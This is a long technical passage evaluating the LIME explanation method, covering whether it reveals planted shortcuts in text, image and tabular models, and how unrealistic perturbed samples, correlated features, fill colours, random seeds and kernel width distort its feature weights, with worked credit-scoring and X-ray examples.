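Bastings, Ebert and colleagues (2021) tested harder shortcuts in *Will You Find These Shortcuts?* by adding invented words to film reviews and to Wikipedia comments labelled as toxic or not. In the simplest version, one word determined the label. In another, the word counted only if a second word was also present, and in a third, the order of two words determined the label. The researchers confirmed that the models had learned these rules by testing them on texts where only the planted words predicted the label. The models were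 almost always right, while models trained on the original data did no better than chance.

They then counted how many of the planted words LIME ranked at the top, using only the first position for one-word shortcuts and the first two for the others. A precision of 1 means LIME found them all. The table gives the range of precision across three datasets, with 3,000 perturbed samples, for BERT (a language model from Google) and an LSTM (an older type of network).

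| Shortcut | Precision, LSTM | Precision, BERT |
|---|---|---|
| One word | 1.00 | 0.98–1.00 |
| A word that counts only with a second word | 0.66–0.85 | 0.59–0.88 |
| Two words whose order matters | 0.66–0.85 | 0.71–0.78 |

LIME scored 0.59, which means its top two places held little more than one of the two words on average. It therefore missed part of the shortcut, and a reader who sees only half of a rule may not recognise it. The same problem occurred with the rule that combined late payments and high debt.

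LIME's results also depended on its settings. With 100 perturbed samples instead of 3,000, precision for a single word fell to 0.67 in one of the BERT tests. LIME did better when it replaced words with an unknown-word marker than when it deleted them, as the original method does. Bastings and colleagues ran each test on only one trained model, so small differences mean little.

No competing method beat LIME in every test. For BERT, a simple measure of how strongly the output reacts to each word had a precision of at least 0.99 in seven of the nine tests, much higher than LIME's. For the LSTM, the same measure's precision was only about 0.5 in six of the nine. LIME was more consistent, which is useful to a bank that buys a model without knowing how it works inside.

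In 2025, Eshuijs and colleagues tested LIME on the actors' names they had planted as shortcuts. They ran each of 1,000 positive reviews twice, once with the name of an actor linked to negative reviews and once with a random name, and compared LIME's weights for the two kinds of name. LIME ranked the shortcut names above the random ones about as well as the researchers' own method, which traces how the network processes each word internally. Both did better than Integrated Gradients, a method based on how the output changes as the input is gradually introduced.

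However, LIME's two sets of weights were less clearly separated than those from the researchers' method, which made it harder to choose a cut-off above which a name should raise suspicion. A validator would have to choose the cut-off without knowing which names were shortcuts. LIME also had to run the model 3,000 times per review, while the researchers' method needed one run but required access to the model's internals.

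### Planted shortcuts in images

Shortcuts in images have proved harder for LIME to reveal. In *Do Feature Attribution Methods Correctly Attribute Features?*, Zhou, Booth and colleagues (2021), including LIME co-creator Marco Tulio Ribeiro, tested LIME and four other methods on photographs of birds. They assigned one of two labels to each photograph at random, so the birds were useless for predicting the labels. They then altered every image that had one of the two labels, using a watermark, a blur, added noise, or a change of brightness or colour. A model that scored above 95% had to be relying almost entirely on the alteration, so a faithful explanation should have put nearly all its weight on the altered area.

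None of the five methods did this consistently. SHAP performed best, putting an average of 69% of its weight in areas that covered 40% of the image. Random weighting would have put 40% there, so even SHAP was far from giving a clear answer. The models must have relied more on the alterations as their accuracy improved during training, but LIME's weights did not reliably reflect this.

Zhou and colleagues found that the methods often detected the presence of a watermark better than its absence. A model can use both, because if only images of one species carry a watermark, its absence is evidence for the other species. LIME can cover a watermark and record how the output changes, but it can't add one to a photograph that lacks it. Its explanation for an image without a watermark will therefore tend to highlight something else, such as the bird.

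Suppose a hospital's model treats a mark left by the portable X-ray machine as evidence of pneumonia, and a patient's X-ray comes from the main department, so it lacks the mark. The model may then estimate a lower risk, perhaps low enough that it doesn't flag him. LIME tests the model by removing patches of the image, and no patch of this image contains the mark, so the doctor has little chance of learning why the estimate is low.

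For tables, LIME instead draws replacement values from the training data. If the referral field has only two values, "partner" and "direct", LIME will sometimes change a direct applicant's field to "partner" and record the higher risk the model predicts. Her list could then include "applied directly" with a weight of −0.06. The effect is weaker if the field has many possible values and the model penalises only one.

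### When nobody has named the shortcut

In all these experiments, the researchers knew which feature to look for. Adebayo and colleagues studied what happens when the person reading the explanation doesn't know which feature to look for. They added a hospital tag, a striped pattern or a blurred background to X-rays of hands and knees and to photographs of dogs, then compared faulty models with sound ones. They did not test LIME.

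For gradient maps, which highlight the pixels that most affect the output, they used a standard measure of visual similarity that is close to zero for unrelated images. By their rule of thumb, 0.2–0.4 is weak similarity, 0.5–0.7 moderate and anything above 0.75 high. They made three comparisons, and the ranges below are for four types of gradient map on the hand X-rays.

| Comparison | Better if | Tag | Blur |
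|---|---|---|---|
| Known signal: the faulty model's map and an ideal map showing only the signal | High | 0.65–0.81 | 0.13–0.21 |
| Cause for concern: both models' maps for images without the signal | Low | 0.35–0.75 | 0.24–0.64 |
| False alarm: both models' maps for images with the signal | Low | 0.51–0.68 | 0.47–0.51 |

The maps picked out the tag fairly well when the image contained it and the model relied on it, but they failed to pick out the blur under the same conditions. The false-alarm scores are worrying because the maps also tended to mark the tag for the model that had not learned the shortcut. The method that was best at finding the tag had the worst false-alarm score.

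The middle row is harder to interpret. Adebayo and colleagues concluded that the maps did not reveal an unknown tag, yet the two models' maps did differ: three of the four scores were below 0.4, which is weak similarity on their own scale. But a hospital with only one model has no sound version to compare it with, and even if it did, someone would have to recognize that the difference indicated a problem.

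The researchers therefore also ran a study with 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine-learning model. Participants saw a dog-breed classifier and rated how likely they were to recommend it, from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely). The researchers told one group about possible spurious signals and left the other group uninformed. These are the median ratings:

| Explanation shown | Sound model, uninformed | Faulty model, uninformed | Sound model, informed | Faulty model, informed |
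|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 4 | 3 | 4 |
| Gradient map | 4 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| Concept test | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Influential training images | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

Among uninformed participants, every kind of explanation lowered the median rating of the faulty model from 4 to 3. Adebayo and colleagues did not count this as rejection because 3 is the middle of the scale. Informed participants did reject the faulty model, but only when they saw the concept test, which measures how much the model depends on a feature named in advance.

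That verdict may be slightly too harsh. With gradient maps, uninformed participants gave the sound model a 4 and the faulty one a 3, while people without explanations gave both a 4. The maps seem to have made some participants more cautious about the faulty model. With influential training images, both models got a 3, so those explanations may have just made people doubtful of both. In a bank or hospital, though, a doubtful reader with no specific objection might well approve the model anyway.

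A more recent paper, *Feature salience* (Clark, Oliveira and colleagues, 2026), strengthens the worry about false alarms. The researchers trained models to tell cats from dogs on three versions of the training pictures. In the first, 80% of the dog pictures and 20% of the cat pictures had a faint watermark. In the second, half of each did, which made the watermark useless as a clue. In the third, no picture had one. The first model's AUC fell from 0.92 to 0.79 on pictures where the watermark was no longer informative, which clearly shows that the model had used it.

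The explanations hardly reflected this difference. All five methods gave the watermarked area about twice the importance of an average part of the picture, whichever model they were explaining. Whether the watermark had been informative in training accounted for only 2–3% of the variation in its importance, while its presence in the picture accounted for at least 45%. Its importance was even higher for models trained without watermarks. Clark and colleagues concluded that these methods mainly respond to whatever stands out in a picture.

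They did not test LIME. It should give little weight to a watermark that the model ignores, unless whatever LIME covers the watermark with affects the output. But the result does show that the husky experiment was missing a test. Ribeiro and colleagues needed to run LIME on a classifier that ignored snow and check that the snow disappeared from the explanation.

### Information that people can't see

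In *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)*, Cardozo, Islas Montero and colleagues (2022) objected that the similarity scores used by Adebayo and colleagues are hard to interpret. They showed that heat maps of pure noise scored about the same as useful ones on two of the three measures. They proposed replacing the human reader with a computer program and measuring how often it could tell, from an explanation alone, whether a model relied on a shortcut.

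For each planted signal, Cardozo and colleagues trained 100 models that relied on it and 100 that did not. They trained their program on the explanations of 140 of these models and tested it on the other 60. A score of 0.5 would mean guessing. With heat maps from Integrated Gradients, the program scored between 0.72 and 0.83 on one set of simple computer-drawn shapes and at least 0.98 on another. On the second set, it was almost always right even for images that lacked the signal and came from a class unrelated to it. The researchers saw nothing in those maps that would have alerted a person.

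So explanations can contain information about a shortcut that people miss. But this only partly answers Adebayo and colleagues, because the program had already learned from 70 models with the shortcut it was looking for, and in that sense the shortcut was not unknown. A hospital that suspected nothing would have no such models to learn from. The images were also far simpler than X-rays, and the study tested Integrated Gradients rather than LIME.

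Another way to use this information is to look for patterns across many explanations. *Uncovering shortcut learning in audio classifiers by discovering recurring concepts* (2026) presents a system that does this for sound recordings. The researchers planted five spurious sounds, and the models learned four of them as shortcuts. The system clearly described three of the four, but described the fourth, wind, only as a continuous noise. It raised no false alarms for models that had not learned a shortcut. These results are encouraging for automatic searches, but the study tested the whole system, not a person reading LIME's lists one at a time.

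Research on LIME itself often doesn't address whether it reveals shortcuts a model has learned. Knab and colleagues found no accepted standard for evaluating LIME's many versions, and papers that propose a new version often compare it only with the original. Such a comparison can show, for example, that the new version is more stable, but not whether either version would find a shortcut.

### What it takes to catch a shortcut

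LIME can reveal a shortcut only if the features it weights capture the shortcut and the reader can recognise it. Snow, a hospital tag or the word "Posting" can be a separate patch or word, and people recognise it immediately, but a blur or a shift in colour may not correspond to any single patch. Even when a shortcut is easy to see, LIME may not reveal it. When Zhou and colleagues varied how conspicuous their alterations were, the weights from most methods, including LIME, showed no consistent trend. In a lender's table, column names make a shortcut easier to recognise, but a model can also piece together the same information from several correlated columns, and LIME may then divide the weight among them or give it to the wrong one.

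The reader also has to suspect the feature that LIME highlights. The students in the husky experiment saw two revealing mistakes, and the newsgroup participants could quickly dismiss email headers as irrelevant. But most of the informed participants in Adebayo and colleagues' study did not reject the faulty model, even though they had been warned. A doctor who sees "X-ray taken on a portable machine" in an explanation might find it reasonable, since the sickest patients can't leave their beds. A later section covers how clinicians respond to biased models.

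Finally, the reader needs a case that contains the shortcut. Suppose the referral partner sent one applicant in 50. A validator who reads 20 randomly chosen lists has only about a one-in-three chance of seeing any of the partner's applicants (1 − 0.98²⁰ ≈ 0.33). If she already suspects the partner, she can select its applicants and read their lists.

Even then, a short list may leave the partner out. For lists of up to six features, the package chooses features by how much they improve the fit, and a rare value affects few of the perturbed samples. A feature on its own improves the fit by roughly its squared weight times $p(1-p)$, where $p$ is the share of samples in which it is on. The factor $p(1-p)$ is 0.1875 for a range covering a quarter of applicants, but only 0.0196 for a partner who sent one in 50, so the partner would need about three times the weight to improve the fit as much.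 Lists of more than six features don't have this bias.

These difficulties can all arise even when everyone involved wants to find the shortcut. Research cited by Adebayo and colleagues shows that someone can also deliberately build a model so that LIME does not show a feature the model uses.

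## How artificial inputs and correlated features distort the weights

Many of the perturbed samples LIME uses look nothing like real cases. Someone can exploit this to deceive LIME by building a model that makes unfair decisions about real applicants but gives harmless-looking outputs on everything else. Patel mentions this attack in *When Feature Representation Changes Local Explanations* (2026). Even when a model isn't designed to deceive, LIME runs it on the same artificial cases and fits the weights to its outputs.

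### Applicants who do not exist

For tables, LIME draws each column's new value independently. Garreau and von Luxburg point out that two features can therefore be highly correlated in the training data but not in the samples. Loan amount and monthly repayment, for example, normally rise together. With the default quartiles, one perturbed sample in 16, or about 310 of the 5,000, combines a loan from the largest quarter with a repayment from the smallest. One such sample might pair a £30,000 loan with a repayment of £40 a month, at which rate the loan would take more than 60 years to repay.

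The lender has no records of such borrowers, so training did nothing to make the model's estimates for them sensible. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026), a taxonomy of attribution methods, calls a model's behaviour on such inputs extrapolation. LIME weights the resulting estimate as heavily as one for a realistic applicant at the same distance.

Many models store occupation as a set of yes/no columns, one for each occupation. If LIME receives those columns, it switches each one separately and, as Patel notes, creates people with two occupations or none. Users can avoid this by giving LIME a single occupation column marked as categorical, so that it draws one occupation at a time. Patel considers this only a partial fix, because LIME still draws the occupation independently of the other features and could, for example, assign the occupation "judge" to a 19-year-old.

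With text, LIME's artificial inputs are broken sentences. *LIME-LLM* (2026), which proposes having a language model write the altered texts, gives the example of "The movie was bad" becoming "movie bad". Broken sentences may do less harm than the unrealistic borrowers. In tests by Bastings and colleagues, LIME nearly always ranked a planted one-word shortcut first, even though its altered reviews were hardly natural English.

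Burger (2026), in *Target-Model Skill in Explainable AI*, measured how unusual LIME's samples are for tabular data. The model was a random forest with six features from US census data, including age, working hours, occupation and marital status. Burger called a sample anomalous if it was farther from its nearest real records than 90% of a reference group of real people were. By this test, 35.9% of LIME's samples were anomalous, compared with 10.1% of a separate group of real people. Only 0.2% broke a physical limit, for example by having negative working hours, so most of the anomalies were possible but unlikely.

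The problem is worst when features are strongly correlated. Burger showed this by adding random noise to pairs of features measured from breast tumour cells. Radius and perimeter have a correlation of about 0.998. When Burger added noise to each independently, 66.4% of the resulting points were in regions with hardly any real data, compared with 11.7% when the noise preserved the correlation. For radius and texture, which have a correlation of about 0.31, preserving the correlation only reduced the share from 7.5% to 7.3%.

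Burger also tested whether more realistic samples would change the explanations, by fitting the same kind of surrogate to complete records of real people similar to the case. This surrogate's top feature differed from LIME's in 90% of 250 cases. LIME's surrogate was also less accurate. Its output for the case itself differed from the model's by 0.089 on average, compared with 0.043 for the surrogate fitted to real records.

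The 90% figure overstates the effect of broken correlations because LIME drew values from the whole population, while the comparison method used only the 150 nearest records. Burger therefore shuffled the columns of the nearby records, which broke the links between features but kept each feature's values. This changed the top feature in 20.4% of cases, while drawing a second set of intact records changed it in 8.0%. The shuffled version was about as accurate as the intact one on real people. In these data, broken correlations explain only a modest part of the gap, and much of the rest may come from how far away LIME's samples are.

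Training a second model to generate plausible cases could keep the samples realistic, but *Local Additive Feature Attribution* notes that someone would then have to verify that model too.

### Two income fields that always match

Unrealistic samples can make LIME's weights misleading even when the surrogate fits perfectly. Suppose a lender records the income an applicant states, $a$, and the income her employer confirms, $b$, both in thousands of pounds. It only processes applications in which the two match, so $a = b$ for every real applicant. Now take three models that calculate a credit score, where higher is better:

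$$f_1 = a, \qquad f_2 = b, \qquad f_3 = 2a - b.$$

An applicant who earns £70,000 gets a score of 70 from all three models. No test on real applicants could distinguish them, but LIME can, because it alters $a$ and $b$ separately.

| Model | Score for a real applicant on £70,000 | LIME weights per £1,000 | LIME weights with default ranges |
|---|---|---|---|
| $a$ | 70 | 1, 0 | +40, 0 |
| $b$ | 70 | 0, 1 | 0, +40 |
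| $2a - b$ | 70 | 2, −1 | +80, −40 |

The third column shows LIME's weights with the division into ranges switched off. The package reports these weights per standard deviation, but the table gives them per £1,000 because that is easier to read. The last column uses a result from Garreau and von Luxburg. For a linear model, the default weight is the model's coefficient multiplied by the difference between the average value in the applicant's own range and the average across the other ranges. Here the top quarter of incomes averages 70 and the other three average 20, 30 and 40, so the difference is 70 − 30 = 40. The kernel width does not affect this result.

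In one sense, every row is faithful. The weights (1, 0) correctly show that changing $b$ alone never affects the first model, and (0, 1) correctly show that changing $a$ alone never affects the second. The weights (2, −1) are also correct, because the third model's score falls by one point if $b$ rises by £1,000 and $a$ stays the same. A validator should want to know this, because if the lender stopped checking that the fields matched, a typing error that added £10,000 to the confirmed income would lower an applicant's score by ten points.

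For the applicant, though, all three lists can mislead. The first suggests that the income her employer confirms is irrelevant, and the second suggests the same about the income she states. Yet both fields rise with her salary and predict her score equally well. The third list is the worst, because it suggests that a higher confirmed income counts against her. If she got a raise of £1,000, both fields would go up and all three models would give her one more point. She could work this out by adding the two weights, which sum to 1 in every row of the third column, but she would have to know that the fields always match. (Grouping related features, which a later section covers, relies on the same idea.)

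The weights can be arbitrarily extreme. For example, the model $10a - 9b$ also gives every real applicant the same score as the other models, but LIME would report weights of 10 and −9. These models all fit the training data equally well, so the lender's choice of training method determines which one it gets. This is one reason rankings can change when a lender retrains its model.

Salih, Raisi-Estabragh and colleagues (2023), in *A Perspective on Explainable Artificial Intelligence Methods*, make the same point about medical data. A LIME weight describes what happens when one feature changes and the others stay the same, which they call unrealistic when groups of features change together. They trained four types of model to recognise people who had had a heart attack, using ten features, most of them correlated, from 1,500 participants in the UK Biobank health study. The models were similarly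 accurate. For one participant, LIME listed alcohol consumption as evidence for a heart attack in two models and against it in the other two. It listed body mass index as evidence for a heart attack in one model and against it in three. LIME may still have described each model correctly, because the models may have used the features differently, as the three income models do. But a doctor would have little justification for treating any one of the lists as a statement about heart disease.

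### Faithful to the model or to the data

Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020), in *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, describe the same choice between two versions of SHAP. The first replaces features without regard to their correlations, much as LIME does, and the second accounts for them. In the income example, the average income is 40, so there are 30 points to explain. The first version gives (30, 0), (0, 30) and (60, −30) for the three models. The second gives (15, 15) for all three, because once either field is known, the other adds no information.

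The equal split would reassure the applicant, but it hides which field the model uses. Splitting credit this way can also credit a feature that the model doesn't use. Chen and colleagues trained a model to predict death within five years without giving it people's body mass index. The second version of SHAP still gave body mass index some of the credit, because it was correlated with features the model had, such as waist size. The researchers suggest that this could help detect a model that relies indirectly on a sensitive feature its developers excluded. But anyone who took the explanation as a list of the model's inputs would wrongly conclude that body mass index was one of them.

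For loan applicants, Chen and colleagues recommend the version of SHAP that ignores correlations. They trained a model to predict default on data from LendingClub, a peer-to-peer lender, then changed each applicant's features to the average one by one, starting with those SHAP ranked highest. The predicted risk fell much faster with the rankings from the version that ignores correlations, which is reasonable evidence that this version identifies the inputs the model responds to. However, like this version, the test changed each feature without changing correlated features, which a real borrower often can't do. Someone who wants a smaller monthly repayment must usually borrow less or take longer to repay.

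LIME would face the same trade-off if all its samples were realistic. If $a$ and $b$ were always equal, its regression could not separate them, and the ridge penalty would divide the weight equally between them. Separating them is useful when one is a shortcut. If $a$ were a legitimate input and $b$ were a shortcut that happened to match it in all past records, LIME's unrealistic samples would reveal which one the model used.

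### What LIME does with features the model never uses

Another advantage of drawing features independently is that LIME gives unused features in a table a weight of zero, apart from sampling noise, as Garreau and von Luxburg proved. When every sample counts equally, a feature's weight is the difference between the model's average output inside the applicant's range for that feature and its average output outside it. If the model ignores feature $j$, its output depends only on the other features, which LIME draws independently of $j$, so the two averages are equal. The kernel doesn't change this, because each sample's weight is a product of one factor per feature, and the factor for $j$ cancels out. On real records, the two averages would usually differ. For example, applicants with a high confirmed income would have higher scores on average even under a model that used only their stated income.

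The proof assumes that the model's output is bounded, as a probability always is, that the features are numerical and divided into ranges, and that the case lies within the range of the training data. It also assumes that LIME keeps every feature in the final equation and fits that equation without the ridge penalty, though the penalty hardly matters with 5,000 samples. The theorem doesn't formally cover categories, such as the referral partner in a lender's table, but the reasoning should carry over as long as LIME draws them independently too.

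The theorem's guarantee also requires an impractical number of samples. By its formula, even a table with only ten features needs more than 10<sup>17</sup>. So the evidence for normal runs comes from experiments. Garreau and von Luxburg ran LIME 100 times on a model of wine quality that ignored six of its features. The weights of those six stayed around zero, with some noise.

This noise can be estimated roughly by assuming that the model's outputs have a standard deviation of 0.2. With 5,000 samples, the weight of an unused feature that is on in a quarter of them has a standard error of about 0.007. For a referral partner that sent one applicant in 50, the standard error is about 0.02, so noise alone is unlikely to explain the +0.06 on the declined applicant's list. With only 150 samples, the default in the DEEL project's version, the standard error is about 0.04 even for the more common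 feature, and a weight of +0.06 would not be unusual.

### Where false attributions still come from

The theorem still allows false attributions to arise in several ways. The simplest occurs when the explanation lists more features than the model uses. If a model uses only four of its 20 inputs, a list of ten must include six that it ignores, and noise determines which six. Their bars will be short, but a reader may not realise that they mean nothing.

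LIME can also list a feature that the model uses for other people but not for this applicant, as the earlier example of late payments and the referral partner showed. Garreau and von Luxburg found this with a two-input decision tree whose output was high in one small region and flat elsewhere. LIME still gave the first input a large weight for cases far from that region if they fell within the region's range on that input. Their formula implies that, with the package's default width, the weight is about 64% of what it would be for a case inside the region. They expect such artefacts to be less visible when there are many features, because fewer cases line up with the region in this way.

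Unrealistic samples can also lead LIME to give weight to a feature that the model ignores for every real applicant. The theorem applies only if the model ignores the feature for every sample LIME might draw, including applicants who couldn't exist. Suppose that every real applicant's loan and repayment fall in matching quarters, so that the largest quarter of loans have the largest quarter of repayments. The lender's model adds 0.16 to the risk for people who came through the referral partner, but only if the two quarters don't match. The rule is contrived, but it affects no real applicant, so nothing in the training data contradicts it. However, LIME draws the loan and the repayment separately, so they don't match in three quarters of its samples. If all samples counted equally, LIME would give the partner a weight of 0.75 × 0.16 = +0.12, twice the figure on the declined applicant's list.

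### A noise feature at the top of the list

*On the Art and Science of Explainable Machine Learning* (Hall, 2018) reports a case in which LIME gave the largest contribution to a feature that was pure noise. Hall simulated data with four features that determined the outcome and eight that were noise, then switched about 15% of the outcomes at random. Hall trained a gradient boosting machine, a model that combines many small decision trees, on this data and explained three of its predictions. Hall compared LIME with tree SHAP, which computes Shapley values from the structure of the trees and needs no surrogate.

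| Prediction explained | Model's output | Surrogate's output | Surrogate's R² | One noise feature in LIME | The same feature in tree SHAP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low (10th percentile) | 0.16 | 0.13 | 0.72 | Outweighed by the real features | Outweighed by the real features |
| Median | 0.30 | 0.47 | 0.57 | Fairly large | Relatively large |
| High (90th percentile) | 0.82 | 0.86 | 0.40 | Largest of all | Small |

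Hall initially left open whether the noise feature ranked high in the last row because of LIME or because the model had learned to use the noise. The comparison with tree SHAP points to LIME, and Hall suggested that the noise feature might happen to correlate linearly with the model's output near that case. In the middle row, both methods gave the noise feature a sizeable share, so the model had probably learned to rely on it by chance, and LIME seems to have reported this correctly.

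The $R^2$ of 0.40 was the lowest of the three, so a validator who checked it would have had reason to doubt the list. But the surrogate's output for that case, 0.86, was close to the model's 0.82, and a validator who compared only the outputs would have worried about the median case instead. Hall recommends always checking the fit and also looking at the surrogate's constant, because samples from outside the normal range of the data can make the constant unrealistic.

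This example doesn't contradict the theorem. Hall's version of LIME used the Lasso and divided only the four real features into ranges, and the model may not have ignored the noise completely. Three predictions from one model also can't show how often LIME makes this mistake.

### The Bank Underground simulation

Larger simulations suggest that even mild correlations cause trouble, but it is easy to misread what they measure. In June 2026, Cickovic and Serafino described an experiment in *Explainability in machine learning*, a post on Bank Underground, where Bank of England staff publish their own views, which are not necessarily the Bank's. Both work in the Bank's Model Review and Development Division.

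Cickovic and Serafino generated two datasets, each with 50,000 rows and 50 features. The features were independent in one dataset and correlated in the other, to a degree the researchers consider typical of credit-risk data. The median absolute correlation was about 0.20, and a few pairs were much more strongly correlated. In both datasets, the outcome was a weighted sum of the features plus noise. The researchers trained a linear regression, a random forest, a gradient boosting model and a neural network on each dataset. They explained every model with LIME, SHAP and two methods that describe a model's overall behaviour, partial dependence plots and permutation importance. Partial dependence plots show how the average prediction changes with one feature. Permutation importance measures how much accuracy falls when a feature's values are shuffled.

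They then ranked the features by each method and compared the top ten with the true ranking, using a rank correlation that is 1 for identical orders, 0 for unrelated orders and −1 for opposite ones. They repeated the procedure 500 times. With independent features, the agreement was close to 1 for all methods. With correlated features, the median agreement typically fell to between 0.3 and 0.8, depending on the method and the model, and some runs were negative. In many runs, one of the three most important features dropped far down the ranking or out of the top ten, while features with little or no importance moved up.

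The "true" ranking came from the coefficients that generated the data, so a method could disagree with it because it explained the model badly, or because it correctly explained a model that had learned something else. Suppose the outcome depends only on $a$, but the model has learned to use $b$, which is almost identical. LIME would correctly give all the weight to $b$, but that would count as a mistake in this experiment. Cickovic and Serafino conclude that the methods obscure what drives a model's behaviour, but their comparison does not establish this. To test it, they would have had to compare each ranking with the model's own responses.

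In *From Model Explanation to Data Misinterpretation*, Wang, Ragodos and colleagues (2024) tested whether model explanations are reliable evidence about the data, and their results suggest that model error is an important part of the problem. They simulated 81 datasets that varied in the number of features, the strength of the correlations and the complexity of the relationships, and chose the most accurate model for each. They ran LIME on the formula that generated the data to get the true feature ranking, then compared it with LIME's ranking for the trained model. Because both rankings came from LIME, many of its distortions should have affected them equally. Feature correlation was still the main cause of disagreement, so the trained models probably used the features differently from the formula. High accuracy was necessary for good agreement but didn't guarantee it.

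This matters because many readers treat attributions as facts about the world. Wang and colleagues reviewed 181 business research papers that made substantial use of SHAP or LIME and found that 42.5% interpreted the explanations as evidence about the real outcome rather than the model. In leading journals, the share was 16.1%. Someone studying why borrowers default gets an unreliable ranking whether the model or LIME is at fault. A loan officer who needs to know why the model refused an applicant can't use these percentages or the Bank Underground figures as an error rate for LIME.

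### How the fill colour changes an image explanation

The colour that LIME uses to hide patches can change the model's answer, as it did for Sokol and Flach's photograph of an Eskimo dog. These are the network's answers for the whole picture and for versions with only the most important patch left uncovered:

| Version of the photograph | Eskimo dog | Top answer |
|---|---|---|
| Intact | 83% | Eskimo dog |
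| All but one patch filled with their own average colours | 77% | Eskimo dog |
| All but one patch filled with black | 9% | Siberian husky (59%) |

Filling the hidden patches with average colours leaves the dog's outlines visible, so the one remaining patch looks almost sufficient on its own. With black, the patch is clearly insufficient, and even chihuahua gets a higher probability (17%) than the right breed. But black isn't neutral either, because it creates large dark areas and hard edges that were not in the photograph.

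The fill colour also changed the explanation. Sokol and Flach ran LIME twice with the same on/off combinations, so only the colour differed. With average colours, the two most important patches had weights of 0.41 and 0.33. With black, the weights were 0.30 and 0.33, so the second patch ranked above the first.

Sokol and Flach argue that filling covered regions with their average colour casts doubt on the best-known LIME explanation, which showed a faulty wolf classifier relying on snow. Snow covered this way is off-white and still looks like snow, so covering it may hardly affect the output. The criticism of the method is fair, but the error would tend to make snow look less important than it was. Ribeiro and colleagues also knew from the classifier's training pictures and predictions that it used snow, so that finding still stands. The more serious risk is that average colours would hide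 a pale, uniform shortcut that nobody already knew about.

*Missingness Bias in Model Debugging* (2022) reports that convolutional networks, a common type of image model, can misclassify a picture when a small part of it is masked, no matter which part. The networks seem to respond to the pattern of masking rather than to what remains visible. As a result, LIME's explanations can be inconsistent and indistinguishable from random ones. A patch that played no part in the original prediction can get a large weight if the fill itself affects the output. The theorem about unused features doesn't rule this out, because it applies only to tables.

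On a chest X-ray, any colour LIME uses to cover a patch has a medical meaning. Air looks black, and infected lung tissue that has filled with fluid looks whiter. If LIME covers a pale shadow in the lung with black, the patch looks more like healthy lung, so the model's estimate of pneumonia should fall and the shadow gets a large weight. If LIME uses the patch's own average grey, the patch stays pale, so the estimate may barely change and the shadow gets almost no weight. If LIME covers a healthy patch with white, it may create a sign of pneumonia that the patient doesn't have.

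## Why the listed features change between runs, settings and retrained models

Suppose a validator runs LIME on the declined applicant's case on Monday and again on Friday, and the referral partner appears only on Monday's list. LIME may have drawn different random samples, someone may have changed a setting, or the lender may have retrained the model in between. Knab and colleagues point out that someone who sees only the results can't tell which of these caused the change. The cause matters because each one needs a different remedy. Drawing more samples reduces random variation, but it doesn't settle which settings the validator should use, and it won't make a retrained model rely on the same features as the old one.

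### New random samples

The black-box model normally gives the same output for the same input, so the randomness comes from LIME's choice of altered copies. This choice affects the weights because the surrogate misses most outputs by some amount, called the residual. The residuals differ from sample to sample, so a run can overstate one feature and understate another by chance. If the output were an exact weighted sum of the on/off features, any large enough set of samples would lead to the same weights.

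Take two on/off features with true weights of 0.030 and 0.020. Each is on in half of the samples, independently of the other, and all samples count equally. The residuals have a standard deviation of 0.1. With $n$ samples, the standard error of each fitted weight is

$$\mathrm{SE} = \frac{0.1}{\sqrt{n \times 0.5 \times 0.5}} = \frac{0.2}{\sqrt{n}}.$$

The standard error of the difference between the two weights is √2 times as large, or about 0.283/√$n$. LIME ranks the features wrongly if chance shifts this difference by more than the true gap of 0.010.

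| Samples | Standard error of the difference | Run gives the wrong order | Two runs disagree |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.028 | 36% | 46% |
| 1,000 | 0.009 | 13% | 23% |
| 5,000 | 0.004 | 0.6% | 1.2% |

If the list can include only one of these features, a run with 100 samples shows the wrong one more than a third of the time. The package's default of 5,000 samples nearly eliminates the problem here, but only because the two weights are far enough apart. With true weights of 0.030 and 0.025, 5,000 samples would still give the wrong order about 11% of the time. Close weights are common when a model has many inputs. In *Statistical stability indices for LIME*, Visani, Bagli and colleagues (2020) applied LIME to a credit model with 100 features and found that many of the weights were small and nearly equal.

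Weighting samples by distance makes the variation worse, because a sample with a tiny weight adds almost no information. A common measure of what remains is the effective sample size,

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{\left(\sum_i w_i\right)^2}{\sum_i w_i^2},$$

where $w_i$ is the kernel weight of sample $i$. If all the weights are equal, this is simply the number of samples. If ten samples out of 100 have a weight of 1 and the other 90 have a weight of 0.1, it is only 33. In the example above, that would raise the chance of a wrong order from 36% to about 42%.

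The package lets users fix the random seed, the number from which the computer generates its random draws. LIME then draws the same samples every time and returns the same list, which helps an auditor reproduce an explanation. But the list still depends on which seed was chosen. With 100 samples, 36% of seeds put the two features in the wrong order, and a lender that fixed one of those seeds would get the same wrong order every time. A lender could also try several seeds and keep the list it liked best. The validator can see the variation only by changing the seed, and can reduce it only by drawing more samples or averaging the weights over several runs. Averaging 50 runs of 100 samples is about as good as one run of 5,000.

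### Narrow and wide neighbourhoods

A narrow kernel concentrates on cases like the applicant's, but the number of effective samples drops abruptly as the kernel narrows. The table below shows the effect of applying the package's kernel to 5,000 samples of a dataset with 20 numerical columns, each split into quartiles. One of the samples is the unaltered case, which always has a weight of 1.

| Kernel width | Effective sample size |
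|---|---|
| 3.35 (default) | about 4,960 |
| 1.5 | about 3,700 |
| 1.0 | about 31 |
| 0.75 | about 1 |

At a kernel width of 0.75, the case being explained has about 23 times the weight of all the other samples combined. A single point can't show how any feature affects the prediction, so the ridge penalty, which normally has little effect, dominates the fit and pushes all the feature coefficients towards zero.

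Gaudel, Galárraga and colleagues (2022), in *S-LIME*, varied LIME's kernel width on a random forest trained on wine data. With a width of 0.1, LIME gave every feature a weight of zero. Increasing the width from 0.75 to 100 changed the order of the listed features. (They describe 0.75 as the default, presumably leaving out the factor for the number of columns.) For two wines plotted at many widths, the surrogate never explained more than about 60% of the variation in the model's outputs, and the fit didn't always improve as the kernel widened. A wide kernel makes the list more repeatable, but the list may then describe applicants in general rather than the one whose decision is being explained.

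Gaudel and colleagues' version, s-LIME (Smoothed LIME), avoids the collapse by choosing the samples and the neighbourhood together. Ordinary LIME draws samples from everywhere and gives most of them little weight. For tables, s-LIME adds small random amounts to the applicant's actual values and counts every sample equally. The neighbourhood's width sets the typical size of these amounts, so narrowing it moves the samples closer to the applicant without reducing their effective number. For images, s-LIME fades patches partly towards black instead of switching them off. As the neighbourhood shrinks, the explanation's feature weights approach the model's gradient, the rate at which its output changes when each feature changes slightly. Gaudel and colleagues report that s-LIME is more faithful than LIME.

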